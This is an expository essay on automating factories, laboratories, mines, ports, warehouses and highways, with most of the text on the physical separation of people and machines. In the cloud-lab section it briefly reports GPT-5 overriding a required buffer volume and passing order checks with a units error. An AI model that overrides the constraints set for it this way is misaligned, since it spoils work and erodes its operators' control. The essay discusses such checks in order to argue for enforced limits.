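
Among chips of one square centimetre, 90 percent are intact at a density of 0.1 defects per square centimetre, but only 61 percent are intact at a density of 0.5.

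The ISO standard for cleanrooms grades the air by number. A room of class N may contain at most

10^N × (0.1/d)^2.08

particles per cubic metre that measure d micrometres or more, so each class allows ten times as many as the one below. At 0.5 micrometres, class 3 allows about 35 particles per cubic metre. Class 9, which is roughly ordinary city air, allows 35 million.

Early plants kept whole work areas at class 3 or 4, according to Wright in *Material handling trends in semiconductor cleanrooms*. Filters covered the entire ceiling, and the air flowed down through a perforated floor. But staff carried the wafers around in open cassettes, handled them with tweezers and checked the colour of coatings under a microscope. Workers are the largest source of contamination, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *SMIF for wafer transfer* (2022), so these plants still had the main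 source of contamination inside the room.

The alternative was to seal the wafers in a box. IBM tried this first, in a plant where people could work in street clothes, but *The ASYST SMIF system, integrated with the Tencor Surfscan 7200* reports that the enclosures were usually dirtier than the factory air. Hewlett-Packard took up the idea in the 1980s, and Asyst Technologies turned it into a product called SMIF ("standard mechanical interface"). The wafers travel in a sealed pod that docks with a port on each machine, so they enter the machine without being exposed to the room.

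When manufacturers moved to wafers 300 mm across, around 2000, they adopted a standard pod called the FOUP (front-opening unified pod). Ceiling hoists usually carry these pods between machines. Wright reports that as plants came to trust the pods, they relaxed their cleanroom classes and cut filter coverage to half the ceiling or less. Wright worked for Asyst, which sold pods, but the museum confirms that 300 mm lines throughout the world use the system.

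Isolating the wafer leaves much less air to clean. A room 100 metres square and four metres high holds 40,000 cubic metres of air, whereas 2,000 pods of 0.05 cubic metres hold a total of 100 cubic metres. The enclosed front of each machine adds to that, but nobody works in the enclosed air. The assumption that no dust reaches the wafer now depends on seals and doors, which engineers can test, and much less on how people in the room dress and move.

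Sealing wafers in pods protects them from dirt in the room, but not from dirt inside the processing machines. Semiconductor Digest's *300mm theory and practice* reports that on an early 300 mm line, the machines contributed most of the contamination and the pods added little. Pods also allow plants to surround wafers with an inert gas that would suffocate the staff if it filled the room. Plants fill certain pods this way because some newer materials corrode in moist air or oxygen.

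Every machine needed a new front end to accept the pods. Wright estimates the cost at up to several percent of the price of some machines, and even plants where people still carry the pods by hand have to pay it. Chip makers can justify such costs because idle time, lower yields and damaged wafers are so expensive. A leading-edge plant costs tens of billions of dollars, and writing off $20 billion over five years comes to about $11 million a day, whether or not the plant makes anything. If the plant sells $10 billion of chips a year, raising the yield from 90 to 91 percent is worth about $110 million a year. At $15,000 a wafer, a full pod of 25 holds $375,000 of product.

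A die-casting shop's products aren't valuable enough to justify sealed boxes and ceiling hoists. Even in a chip plant, only the space around the wafer is closed, and technicians still come into the building to service the machines.

### Factories meant to run in the dark

A lights-out factory could run in the dark because nobody on the floor needs to see. The usual example is Fanuc, a Japanese company whose robots have been building other robots since 2001. The press reported in the early 2000s that the company's plant made about 50 robots a day and could run unattended for up to 30 days.

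Running a production line for 30 days between visits is demanding. Suppose the line has 50 machines and a fault in any of them requires a visit. To average 30 days between visits, each machine must average 36,000 hours between faults, or about four years. Spare machines that take over from broken ones would lower this requirement. Fanuc also has unusual advantages, because it makes a narrow range of products, can design them for its robots to assemble, and built the robots itself. It still needs people to bring in materials and repair what breaks.

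In the 1980s General Motors tried heavy automation on a much more variable product, spending tens of billions of dollars on new plants and equipment. At its Detroit-Hamtramck plant, which opened in 1985, robots reportedly sprayed paint on each other instead of on the cars. A robot that repeats a programmed path sprays wherever the path leads, so every car body has to arrive in the right place and order.

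Over the same period, GM's joint venture with Toyota in Fremont, California, used far less automation and built cars with fewer defects and fewer hours of labour than a conventional GM plant. Toyota also managed its workers differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the robots, but it suggests that GM's problem was not a shortage of them.

Tesla later took over the Fremont plant and ran into similar trouble. In 2018, while the company was struggling to raise Model 3 production, Elon Musk wrote that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake". Tesla had already torn out a complicated network of conveyor belts. It had also used a robot to lay fibreglass mats on battery packs, but the robot was bad at picking up the fluffy material. Engineers found no difference in noise between cars with and without the mats, so they got rid of them. Nike had dealt with shoelaces in much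 the same way.

Chinese manufacturers now advertise many "dark factories". Wu and Hong (2026), in *探访“黑灯工厂”* ("Visiting a dark factory"), describe two for Xinhua, the state news agency. At Shenyang Machine Tool, driverless carts take workpieces to more than ten large machining centres through the night, and robot arms load them. Each worker used to tend one or two machines and load them by hand, and a workshop manager credits the new line with a 50 percent rise in productivity. The factory also has software that raises an alarm when it detects open flames or somebody smoking, which suggests that people still go inside.

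The second site is an ore-processing plant belonging to the steelmaker Ansteel. Robots inspect and clean the area around two large grinding mills, and staff run the whole process from a control room two kilometres away. This keeps the operators out of danger, but the plant still depends on their decisions. Wu and Hong's report is good evidence that routine production can run with almost nobody on the floor. It gives no figures for stoppages or repair visits, and it doesn't show how long production could continue without staff.

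### A laboratory that chooses its next experiment

A factory repeats the same operations, but a laboratory has to do something different each time. In a self-driving laboratory, software plans an experiment, robots carry it out, instruments measure the product, and the software uses the measurements to plan the next experiment. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the best-known example, the A-Lab at Berkeley, makes inorganic powders.

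Researchers gave the A-Lab 57 target compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable or very nearly so. For each target, a machine-learning model proposed up to five sets of ingredients by analogy with published recipes for similar compounds, and another model proposed a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the result and put it in an X-ray diffractometer, which records how a powder scatters X-rays. The scattering depends on how the powder's atoms are arranged, so software could use it to estimate how much of the sample was the target.

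If the target made up less than half of the sample, a third program chose another recipe. It assumed that powders react two at a time, and it avoided intermediate products that would leave little energy to drive the final step. It also kept a list of observed reactions so it could skip recipes that would fail in the same way. Over 17 days the A-Lab tried 353 recipes. Only 30 percent produced their target, but by the corrected count, the lab made 36 of the 57 compounds.

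The researchers had chosen targets that suited the machine. They excluded radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, as well as sulfides, which are awkward to handle. The robots worked in open air, so every target also had to be stable in oxygen, carbon dioxide and water. This last requirement cut 432 candidates to 146, and the researchers picked 57 of those with readily available ingredients.

*Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a later system, A-Lab GPSS, that also keeps air away from the samples by working in a sealed glovebox. It can therefore make air-sensitive compounds, though measuring them is only partly automated.

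People also did some of the original A-Lab's work. They loaded powders and containers, cleaned the sample holders and dealt with hardware faults, which occurred at an average rate of 3.9 percent over a year and a half. Researchers obtained two more targets by regrinding some of the failed samples by hand and heating them to higher temperatures, which the robots had no procedure for doing. Staff can handle some laboratory faults remotely, as the title of Sisson's *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026) suggests.

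### Did the A-Lab make anything new?

The original version of the A-Lab paper presented its products as new materials. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none were new. They thought the software had misidentified most of the products and that the rest were already known.

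The main problem was disorder. In a crystal that mixes sodium chloride and potassium chloride, the sodium and potassium atoms share one set of positions at random, whereas in an ordered compound each element has its own. The database behind the predictions lists every compound as ordered, because the calculations cannot represent a position that is part sodium and part potassium. A known disordered material can therefore appear in the database as an unknown ordered one. Leeman and colleagues thought this had happened with about two thirds of the claimed successes.

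Two elements with similar numbers of electrons scatter X-rays almost equally, so X-rays cannot always distinguish them. Leeman and colleagues also objected to looking only for evidence that a target was present. A chemist should first ask whether known materials, including unreacted ingredients, could explain the X-ray pattern. The A-Lab's world model left out disorder, and enclosing the furnaces more tightly could not have corrected that.

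Szymanski and colleagues explained in their *Author Correction* (2026) that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, confirming 36 of the platform's 40 reported successes and judging four inconclusive. They count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, and Leeman and colleagues do not, so some of the remaining dispute is about definitions. I think the critics were right about novelty, which had made the result remarkable.

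A test at the University of Florida suggests that the predictions are a large part of the difficulty. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds that databases listed as stable or close to it. Only three were previously unreported compounds that formed a predicted ordered structure, and ten targets formed disordered structures related to the predicted ones. The targets were mostly metallic compounds and the method differed from the A-Lab's, so the result does not give a success rate for the A-Lab's oxides and phosphates.

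Di Gianluca and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier project by Gautier and colleagues, who worked within one well-understood chemical family and made 15 of 16 predicted compounds. Restricting the chemistry may have made the predictions more reliable, much as restricting a robot's surroundings makes its model more accurate.

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates such failures by asking whether the experiment carried out was the intended one, whether its result informs the next experiment, and whether the record supports the final claim. The A-Lab did fairly well on the first two. Its success rate could not reveal a problem with the third, because the same software that guided the experiments also decided which had succeeded.

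One remedy is to make the software look for evidence against its own hypotheses. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026), language models ran 18 experiments on growing thin films of a battery material. The models tested conditions they predicted would fail as well as ones they predicted would work, and found that the best films grew between 650 and 690 °C. This approach is more likely to expose a wrong hypothesis, provided the measurements are sound.

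### What may a general-purpose model order?

The A-Lab's planning software could do little except plan recipes. A general-purpose language model can propose almost anything, so the laboratory needs limits on what it will accept. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe strict limits of this kind in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. They connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks's cloud laboratory in Boston, an automated laboratory that people operate remotely through software. They wanted to find a cheaper mixture for making proteins without living cells.

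GPT-5 in effect filled in order forms, each specifying the contents of a plastic plate with 384 small wells, using only listed reagents in permitted volumes. A program checked the layout, the controls, the number of repeats and the available stock, and rejected any order that broke the rules. Enough orders failed that the team asked for twice as many designs as it needed. Ginkgo's staff wrote the procedures that controlled the machines. When GPT-5 proposed more than 20 extra reagents, the staff bought those they could find on the market and added them to the list.

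From the fourth round, GPT-5 could also search the internet and run its own code. This is close to the arrangement Robbins found acceptable for opaque machines, with almost unlimited inputs but narrow outputs. A misleading web page might have led the model to waste a plate, but as long as the check worked, the page could not have led to an order for a reagent that was not on the list.

After six rounds, the best mixture produced a test protein for $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best published method. Two of the 480 plates had basic design errors. In one, GPT-5 overrode the required volume of a buffer solution to make room for other ingredients, which overfilled the wells. The team then added a rule to prevent this. In the other, GPT-5's code converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand, so every well contained only glucose and ribose.

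Both plates had passed the check, which mainly tested whether the robots could carry out an order. The first error also shows how such checks tend to grow, as people add a rule after the model does something nobody had thought to forbid. Little is lost by learning this way when a mistake only spoils a plate. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) adds that people were still needed to improve the procedures and handle the reagents.

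Google's research prototype VERID checks more of the physical process. According to Zhang (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* ("AI agents complete closed-loop tests in a wet lab"), it keeps a digital copy of the workbench that tracks the robot arm, the liquid in each well and the supply of pipette tips. Before each run, it looks for problems such as collisions and empty wells. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) says the system encodes limits on container volumes, clearances, stirring speeds and chemical combinations as rules that a computer can check. A simulation must satisfy these rules before the robot moves.

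VERID also came close to repeating the A-Lab's mistake. Zhang reports that in one search for molecules that bind to the protein myoglobin, the system identified a molecule as a better candidate, but a control experiment showed that it did not really recognise its target. The system revised its design rules and did better in the next round. The collision checks could not have caught this error, because the robot had done what it was supposed to do.

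Safety researchers doubt that models can reliably notice hazards. *Safe-SDL* (2026) describes a "Syntax-to-Safety Gap", in which a model can write fluent, valid commands without understanding what they will do to real chemicals. *LABSHIELD* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory robots, responds to the concern that a planning error now leads to a physical hazard with no person in between. On an earlier test, LabSafety Bench, none of the models that Zhou and colleagues evaluated scored above 70 percent at identifying hazards. Newer models may well do better, but a laboratory has little reason to depend on a model's judgement where it can enforce a limit.

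Stocking only reagents that are safe in any combination the robots can produce is simpler than checking each combination for dangerous reactions. A laboratory with 40 reagents has 780 possible pairs and 9,880 possible groups of three, before considering amounts or temperatures. A chemist might manage to restrict the stock this way for sugars, salts and buffers. Biology is harder to restrict because the same harmless ingredients can encode very different DNA sequences, and a simulation of pipettes and wells contains no information about what a sequence does. At Google's laboratory, researchers still review the sequences themselves.

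## Can mines, ports and warehouses be closed when some people must enter?

Owners can use admission control to close these sites to most people and still let in the few who need to work there, as long as the machines' control system reliably tracks each person's position. This approach assumes only that everyone inside carries a tracking device and follows the site's rules, whereas a robot cell's fence keeps everyone out.

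This weaker assumption is harder to check because a tracking system detects only people who carry its tags, so a road with an untagged person on it appears empty. The site therefore still needs a boundary and a way to make sure that nobody crosses it without a tag.

### Driverless trucks in open-pit mines

Open-pit mines suit driverless trucks because the roads are private and the trucks repeat the same trip between an excavator and a dump. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684 such trucks worldwide in July 2026, including "autonomous-ready" ones that may still have drivers. China had 3,843 of them, up from 562 two years earlier according to Mining Technology, though some of the rise may reflect better counting. Australia had 1,024 in July 2025. In April 2026 the manufacturer Komatsu announced its 1,000th driverless truck of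 the largest class, a 290-tonne model at a gold mine in Nevada, according to Pitts (2026).

People work in the pit alongside these trucks. Water-cart drivers wet the roads to keep dust down, grader operators smooth the surface, and fitters come out to breakdowns. People also still load the trucks. After a driverless truck hit an excavator at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland, Australia's Mining Monthly reported that no manufacturer had successfully automated loading.

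The code of practice *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum, advises mines to mark out an "autonomous area" with controlled entry points, perimeter protection and signs. It also suggests separate roads for light vehicles with drivers. Typically, a trained driver stops at the entry point and calls the control room, where the controller checks that the vehicle appears in the right place on the map before letting it in. A vehicle without a tracking unit needs an escort, though the code lists escorting as a risk itself. Even an emergency crew should get a briefing before entering and may also need an escort.

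The tracking unit combines a satellite receiver with a radio, and it reports the vehicle's position, speed and direction. The control system gives each driverless truck permission to use a stretch of road, and gives no other truck permission for the same stretch. The software on line 14 of the Paris metro keeps trains apart in the same way. But a water cart has a driver, who may not stay where the software expects. The system has to leave room for everywhere the cart could have gone since its last report. If that report is τ seconds old, the position error is e and the cart's top speed is v, the cart is somewhere within

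r = e + vτ

of its last reported position. At 40 km/h, with an error of five metres, a report one second old gives a radius of 16 metres. A report ten seconds old gives 116 metres. The radius keeps growing for as long as the radio is silent, so a truck that loses communication has to stop.

Stopping works because a parked truck is usually harmless. For the same reason, the code requires a mine to report a truck that fails to stop on command, but not one that fails to start.

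### Accidents inside the controlled area

WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a collision between a driverless truck and a crewed water cart on a night shift. The control room had directed the truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had signposted or marked it on the ground. The cart was coming the other way, and its driver tried to swerve when the truck began to turn. The driver had minor injuries and the truck was badly damaged.

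The truck detected the cart, but too late to stop from about 40 km/h. If the truck took one second to react and braked at 2 metres per second squared, it would have needed 42 metres to stop. In that time, a cart approaching at the same speed without braking would have covered another 73 metres, so the truck would have had to start reacting when the cart was 115 metres away. At that distance, an oncoming vehicle in its own lane is normal traffic and gives the truck no reason to brake.

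The cart also had a screen that showed the truck's intended path, but the driver wasn't fully aware of it. A screen is a weak safeguard at night because the driver has to look away from the road to use it. The more basic fault was that the mine had released a road in software before building it in the pit. The 2015 code lists "failure to convert virtual intersection to actual on the ground" among its risks. A mine moves its roads as it digs, unlike a metro line, which keeps the same layout for decades, so somebody has to make the map and the ground match again after every change.

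People also skip the entry procedure. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Significant Incident Report No. 214* (2015) describes a collision between a haul truck and a light vehicle, though it does not describe the truck as driverless. Supervisors watched an empty truck leave a single-lane controlled area, assumed that the way was clear, and drove in for a quick inspection. A loaded truck hit them on the way out at about 20 km/h. The entry procedure existed because people could not reliably tell by sight whether the road was clear.

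Restarting can be more dangerous than stopping. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes two trucks that stopped, as designed, when a trailer providing wireless coverage failed. The mine sent two operators to recover them by hand, and both trucks drove forward as the operators tried to climb aboard. Nobody was hurt. After the Goonyella collision, Queensland's chief coal inspector said the equipment had no defects, and the state's mines inspectorate told mine managers to review how they start up after communication outages.

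A robot cell deals with the same danger by requiring someone to check the cell and press reset before the arm can move. This is harder to do with a fleet of trucks, because the person who restarts it may be in a control room far from the pit. The 2015 code warns against restarting a truck remotely without knowing what is around it. The truck also needs a switch that takes it out of driverless operation before anyone climbs aboard, and that a returning radio signal cannot override.

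### How good is the record?

None of these incident reports gives the hours driven, so we can't tell from them whether driverless trucks have fewer accidents than trucks with drivers. They do show that an accident no longer puts a driver at risk. At BHP's Jimblebar hub, one driverless truck slid into another on a road slick with rain, according to Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub*. No workers were there. Permissions could not have prevented the slide, since they work only if a truck can stop within its own stretch of road. In January 2018, lightning struck another driverless truck and blew up a front tyre, which wrecked the cab. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Significant Incident Report No. 260* (2018) records no injuries, because the truck had no driver and the mine kept everyone away until the area was safe.

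People in other vehicles and on foot are still in danger. In May 2019 a semi-autonomous bulldozer hit a crewed excavator at a coal mine in New South Wales, according to the NSW Department of Planning, Industry and Environment's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019). An excavator, unlike a pickup truck, is large enough to protect its operator in most collisions.

Most of the evidence on productivity comes from companies. GlobalData lists higher output, lower fuel use and longer tyre life among the benefits. The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026) reports that 78 converted trucks at Australia's Roy Hill mine have moved more than 500 million tonnes. That shows the method works at full scale, but without a comparison it doesn't show how much driverless operation added. A gain is plausible. If breaks and handovers take an hour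 and a half out of a 12-hour shift, a truck that needs neither can work up to 14 percent longer, though communication outages would use up some of that time.

### Container terminals

A container terminal can give its machines a much more orderly area than a mine can, because containers come in a few standard sizes and the stacks stay in place. At the most automated terminals, driverless vehicles carry containers from the quay to the yard, and gantry cranes on rails stack them. *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a study by the US Government Accountability Office, describes a fence between the automated yard and the areas where people work.

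People still work at both ends of the terminal. On the ship and the quay, lashing crews fasten and release the rods that hold containers on deck, and handle the locks that join one container to the next. On the land side, lorries collect and deliver containers. At many terminals the lorry backs into a bay at the end of a stack, and its driver gets out and stands in a protected spot while the crane works. A remote operator may guide the container over the last few inches onto the lorry. The bay is the only area the driver and the crane share, which makes it much easier to guard than a mine's road network.

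Admission control starts at the gate, where cameras and radio tags identify each lorry. GAO reports that the tags can also keep unauthorised lorries out and show whether a lorry goes only where it should. Clerks at one terminal used to deal face to face with the drivers of nearly 5,000 lorries a day and now do the job from an office.

The safety gain is plausible but poorly measured. One operator told GAO that its terminal had two or three injuries a month before it installed automated gantry cranes, and none in the months since. At the old rate, a month without injuries would happen by chance about one time in 12, so several in a row would be unlikely to happen by chance. But this is one operator's account, and GAO did not find enough studies to draw broad conclusions about the effects of automation. *Container Port Automation* (2021), from the OECD-linked International Transport Forum,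 reached a similar view. Hansa's *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021) summarises it as finding that taking people away from dangerous work is clearly good, but that there was little solid data showing a large overall improvement.

The forum counted 53 terminals with some automation, about 4 percent of world capacity. It found that automated ports were generally no more productive than others, and that size, location and organisation mattered more. Labour cost less but equipment cost more, so the total depended on local wages. An older McKinsey survey had found that automated ports had operating costs 15 to 35 percent lower, but also productivity 7 to 15 percent lower. An executive told McKinsey that quay cranes at fully automated terminals averaged in the low 20s of container moves an hour, compared with the high 30s at many conventional ones. For a ship that required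 3,000 moves, five cranes would need about 27 hours at 22 moves an hour each, and about 16 hours at 37.

GAO's interviews help explain the difference. Rain and fog can obscure a camera when a person in the cab could still see, and somebody has to step in when something happens that the equipment isn't programmed to handle. Two operators said their automated equipment was unexpectedly still slower after several years. Another said its terminal, rebuilt over ten years, had doubled its capacity and become the most productive in the United States, though its machines broke down more often than conventional ones. Much of the gain can come from denser stacking, which matters most at a port with no room to expand.

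A few ports and operators told GAO that it could take 10 to 20 years or more to recover the cost of automating, by which time the equipment may be worn out. One person put the minimum volume for automation at 2.5 to 3 million standard 20-foot containers a year, more than most US ports handle. Building on new land also helps, and one operator said it would not have automated if it had had to build over an existing terminal.

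Operators who have already automated are more positive. *Container Terminal Automation*, from Port Economics, Management and Policy, reports that early adopters underestimated some benefits, such as faster lorry visits and fewer disruptions from labour disputes. These terminals chose automation, presumably because they expected it to suit them, so their experience doesn't contradict the forum's average across ports.

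The two government studies seem to disagree about transhipment ports, where containers move from one ship to another. GAO's interviewees thought these ports suited automation because no lorries or trains complicate the job. The forum thought them poorly suited because their traffic fluctuates so much, and a port can hire extra dockers for a busy week more easily than extra cranes. Both can be right, because transhipment makes each move simpler but the total less predictable. A port with enormous volumes, like Singapore, can therefore benefit where a smaller one would not.

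### Robot-only warehouse floors

In many warehouses, robots carry shelves or bins to workers who stand at the edge of a fenced floor and pick out the goods. The robots use markers on the floor to find their position. Since the workers don't walk the aisles, the owner can pack the shelves closely and run the robots without allowing for pedestrians.

A worker still has to go in when a robot breaks down or drops something. The worker asks for access at a gate, and the software closes part of the floor by stopping the robots there or sending them around it. The worker may also wear a beacon. Amazon has used a vest with one, which lets robots detect the wearer from farther away and change course without anyone marking out the closed area in advance. Robots slow down in an outer zone around the wearer and stop in an inner one.

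The separation formula for robot arms gives a rough size for the inner zone. A robot moving at 2 metres per second that reacts in half a second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared travels 2 metres before it stops. A person walking towards it covers 2.4 metres in that time, so the two must start at least 4.4 metres apart. If the robot has already slowed to 1 metre per second, 2.35 metres is enough. Any error in the beacon's measured position adds to both distances.

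A beacon with a dead battery is more dangerous than one that reports an inaccurate position. The control system can guard against dead batteries by registering each beacon at the gate and halting the robots if a registered beacon stops transmitting. This doesn't protect somebody who climbed the fence without a beacon, so beacons work best in addition to a locked gate.

Closing only part of the floor when someone enters saves a lot of production. Suppose a warehouse has 500 robots and each needs attention once in 1,000 hours, so someone enters every two hours on average. Stopping the whole floor for ten minutes at each entry would lose about 8 percent of the warehouse's working time, while stopping a tenth of the floor would lose under 1 percent. But with a partial closure, the safety guarantee also depends on the worker staying in the closed part.

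### Ocado's fires

The online grocer Ocado goes further by leaving out the aisles. Its robots run on top of a grid and lift bins from stacks underneath. Its warehouse in Andover, in southern England, had two grids, each about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and six metres high. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) says the grids "were not designed for human access".

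A robot caught fire while charging there at 1:41 one morning in February 2019. An electrical fault in the charging unit had ignited the robot's plastic lid, according to BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault*. The air-sampling system failed to detect the fire, and an engineer noticed it at 2:15. Staff tried to put it out themselves. The sprinklers came on at 2:26, but staff turned them off for five minutes, during which the fire grew significantly. Nobody called the fire service until about an hour after the fire started.

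By then the fire was deep in the grid, whose centre was 40 metres from the nearest side. An ordinary warehouse has aisles that separate the racks and let firefighters in. Several hundred firefighters and support staff worked at Andover over four days, and the building was a total loss. A follow-up report, Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Presentation* (2019), concludes that the firefighters could not have changed the outcome, given the delay and the sprinklers. BBC's *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* puts the cost to the company at £100 million.

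No robot struck anyone, so keeping people off the grid worked as intended. Fire safety depended on two other assumptions, that a charger would not ignite a robot and that the detectors would work. Keeping people out made working detectors more important, because fewer people were around to notice smoke. Ocado later fitted more smoke detectors and heat sensors. It also removed the plastic lids, which is the better kind of fix because it leaves less material to burn.

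Three robots collided on the grid at Ocado's Erith warehouse in London in July 2021 and started another fire. *Three AMRs collide resulting in fire at Ocado Erith warehouse*, in Logistics Manager, reports that about 100 firefighters attended and Ocado cancelled thousands of orders. Staff got out unhurt, and Ocado said the damage covered less than 1 percent of the grid, according to Retail Insight Network. The damage was far smaller than at Andover, but the causes differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much the new detectors helped. The Erith fire does show that a robot-only floor still needs protection against collisions between robots.

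### How often people go in

| Site | Who still has to enter | How often | What stops the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-pit mine | Excavator operators, drivers of water carts and graders, fitters | Throughout every shift | Lost communication, an untracked vehicle, heavy rain |
| Container terminal | Lorry drivers and lashing crews at the edges, fitters in the stacks | Up to thousands of lorries a day at the edges, but only for faults in the stacks | Fog, breakdowns, anything outside the machines' programme |
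| Robot-only warehouse | Fitters, people picking up dropped goods | When something breaks or falls | A stranded robot, somebody entering, fire |

The number of entries matters because each one is a chance to make a mistake. Suppose drivers get the entry procedure wrong once in 10,000 times. A mine with 300 entries a day would have about 11 wrong entries a year, while a warehouse with five a day would have one every five or six years. To match the warehouse, the mine's drivers would have to make mistakes one-sixtieth as often, and training is unlikely to achieve that.

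Reducing the number of entries is more promising. Terminals do this by meeting lorries at the end of the stack. Mines can do it by putting fuel stations, workshops and meal rooms where people can reach them without crossing a haul road, and by automating the vehicles that still bring drivers in. For the Gudai-Darri iron ore mine in Western Australia, Rio Tinto and Caterpillar developed a driverless water cart, the kind of vehicle that the truck hit at the unmarked intersection.

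## Why did automated driving move from special roads to self-contained cars?

Automated driving moved into self-contained cars mainly because nobody could get special roads and special cars built at the same time. A mining company can do this because it buys its trucks and builds the roads they use. On public highways, governments own the roads and millions of people own the cars, and neither side gains much by going first. A car that carries its own sensors can use existing roads, so its first owner benefits immediately.

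### Wires under the road

General Motors presented driverless cars as the future at the 1939 World's Fair in New York. In the 1950s the electronics company RCA worked out how a road might steer them. Zworykin and Flory's *Electronic Control of Motor Vehicles on the Highway* describes a cable under the middle of the lane that carries a high-frequency current. A coil on each side of the car picks up a signal from the cable. When the car is centred, the two signals cancel out, and when it drifts, the difference between them drives the power steering.

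To keep cars apart, RCA buried wire loops about the size of a car. A metal body passing over a loop changed the loop's inductance, which a roadside circuit detected. Antennas in the road then transmitted a radio "tail" behind the car, which slowed any equipped car following it. Unlike the tracking units in a mine, the loops detected every car, with or without special equipment. But they responded to metal, so they would have missed a deer or a pedestrian.

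Nebraska's road department tested the loops from 1954 and demonstrated the main features in 1957, on about 300 feet of new road near Lincoln. SPIE's *Hands off the wheel* reports that this cost the state only about $500. RCA later gave reporters rides in self-driving cars on a test track in Princeton, according to Infostory's *Self-Driving Cars Just Around the Corner* (2016).

Other states did not follow. In a June 1958 letter, Flory complained of a "rapidly expanding tangle of administrative troubles" at the national level. Equipping a real road would also have cost much more than a short test. The history site Bunk gives an estimate of up to $200,000 per lane-mile, which might have added more than 40 percent to the cost of the Interstate system.

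Zworykin and Flory foresaw part of the problem. They wrote that any such system would have to be introduced in steps and that automatic and ordinary cars would have to mix freely at every stage, but the next big American attempt relied on keeping the two apart.

### Magnets and platoons

In 1991 Congress told the Department of Transportation to have an automated road or test track running by 1997. The department set up the National Automated Highway System Consortium, nine organisations that included General Motors, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California at Berkeley. In August 1997 the consortium gave rides to 1,350 people on 7.6 miles of carpool lanes near San Diego. Concrete barriers already separated these lanes from other traffic.

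California PATH's *Vehicle Platooning and Automated Highways* describes the best-known demonstration, in which eight Buicks drove in a line, or platoon, 6.5 metres apart. Magnets lay four feet apart along the centre of the lane, and sensors under the bumpers measured their fields to keep each car within three inches of the centre. Engineers could set each magnet with its north pole up or down, so a row of magnets could also encode road features, such as the curve ahead, in binary. The magnets worked equally well under snow, which hides painted lines from a camera.

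Each car used radar to measure its distance from the car in front. It also received the speed and acceleration of that car and of the platoon's leader by radio fifty times a second, so it could start braking almost as soon as they did.

The purpose of driving so close together was capacity. If a platoon has n cars of length L, with a gap g between cars and a longer gap G between platoons, a lane at speed v carries

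q = nv / (nL + (n − 1)g + G)

cars per unit of time. The table uses PATH's figures of 65 mph, 6.5 metres between cars and 60 metres between platoons, with cars 5.1 metres long. The last column takes off a quarter, as PATH did, to leave room for cars to join and leave.

| Cars in each platoon | Cars per lane per hour | With room to join and leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 4,200 | 3,100 |
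| 8 | 5,700 | 4,300 |
| 20 | 7,300 | 5,500 |

Human drivers can move about 2,000 vehicles per lane per hour. Automated cars that each kept 60 metres from the next would carry less traffic than that, so the gain in capacity comes entirely from running cars close together in platoons.

Close spacing also limits how hard cars can hit each other. Suppose the car in front brakes harder than the one behind by Δa. Ignoring reaction time, they touch with a speed difference of

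√(2gΔa),

provided both are still moving. If they brake from 65 mph at 8 and 6 metres per second squared, a gap of 6.5 metres gives a bump at 18 km/h. A gap of 13 metres gives one at 26 km/h, and with more than 18 metres they do not touch at all. Very short and very long gaps are both safer than medium ones. The consortium's simulations agreed: cooperating cars outside platoons collided less often, while cars in platoons had fewer high-speed collisions. Like a force-limited robot arm, a platoon allows contact but keeps it gentle.

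### A lane that checks its users

Platoons need their own lane, with barriers against ordinary cars, animals and debris, and a way to control which cars enter. The Transportation Research Board's *Review of the National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998) lists the checks that early researchers expected to need. Each car would have to pass an equipment test on entry, perhaps while moving, and further tests during the trip. Before leaving the lane, the driver would have to show that they were ready to take over. Such a lane resembles the enclosed road that Robbins later imagined.

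The San Diego demonstration left out much of this. The carpool lanes had no ramps along the way, so the whole platoon started and stopped together. One car left the platoon and rejoined it, but no outside car merged from a ramp. The cars handled a radio failure by widening some gaps to 15 metres. If the steering or brakes failed, however, the system alerted the driver to intervene. A photograph in California PATH's account shows an engineer reading a newspaper at nearly 40 mph. A driver doing that 6.5 metres behind another car would be a poor backup if the brakes failed.

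### Why federal support ended

In December 1997, four months after the demonstration, the Department of Transportation told the consortium that it would withdraw all funding by the following September. The highway law that paid for the work had expired, and the department preferred devices that carmakers could sell sooner, such as collision warnings.

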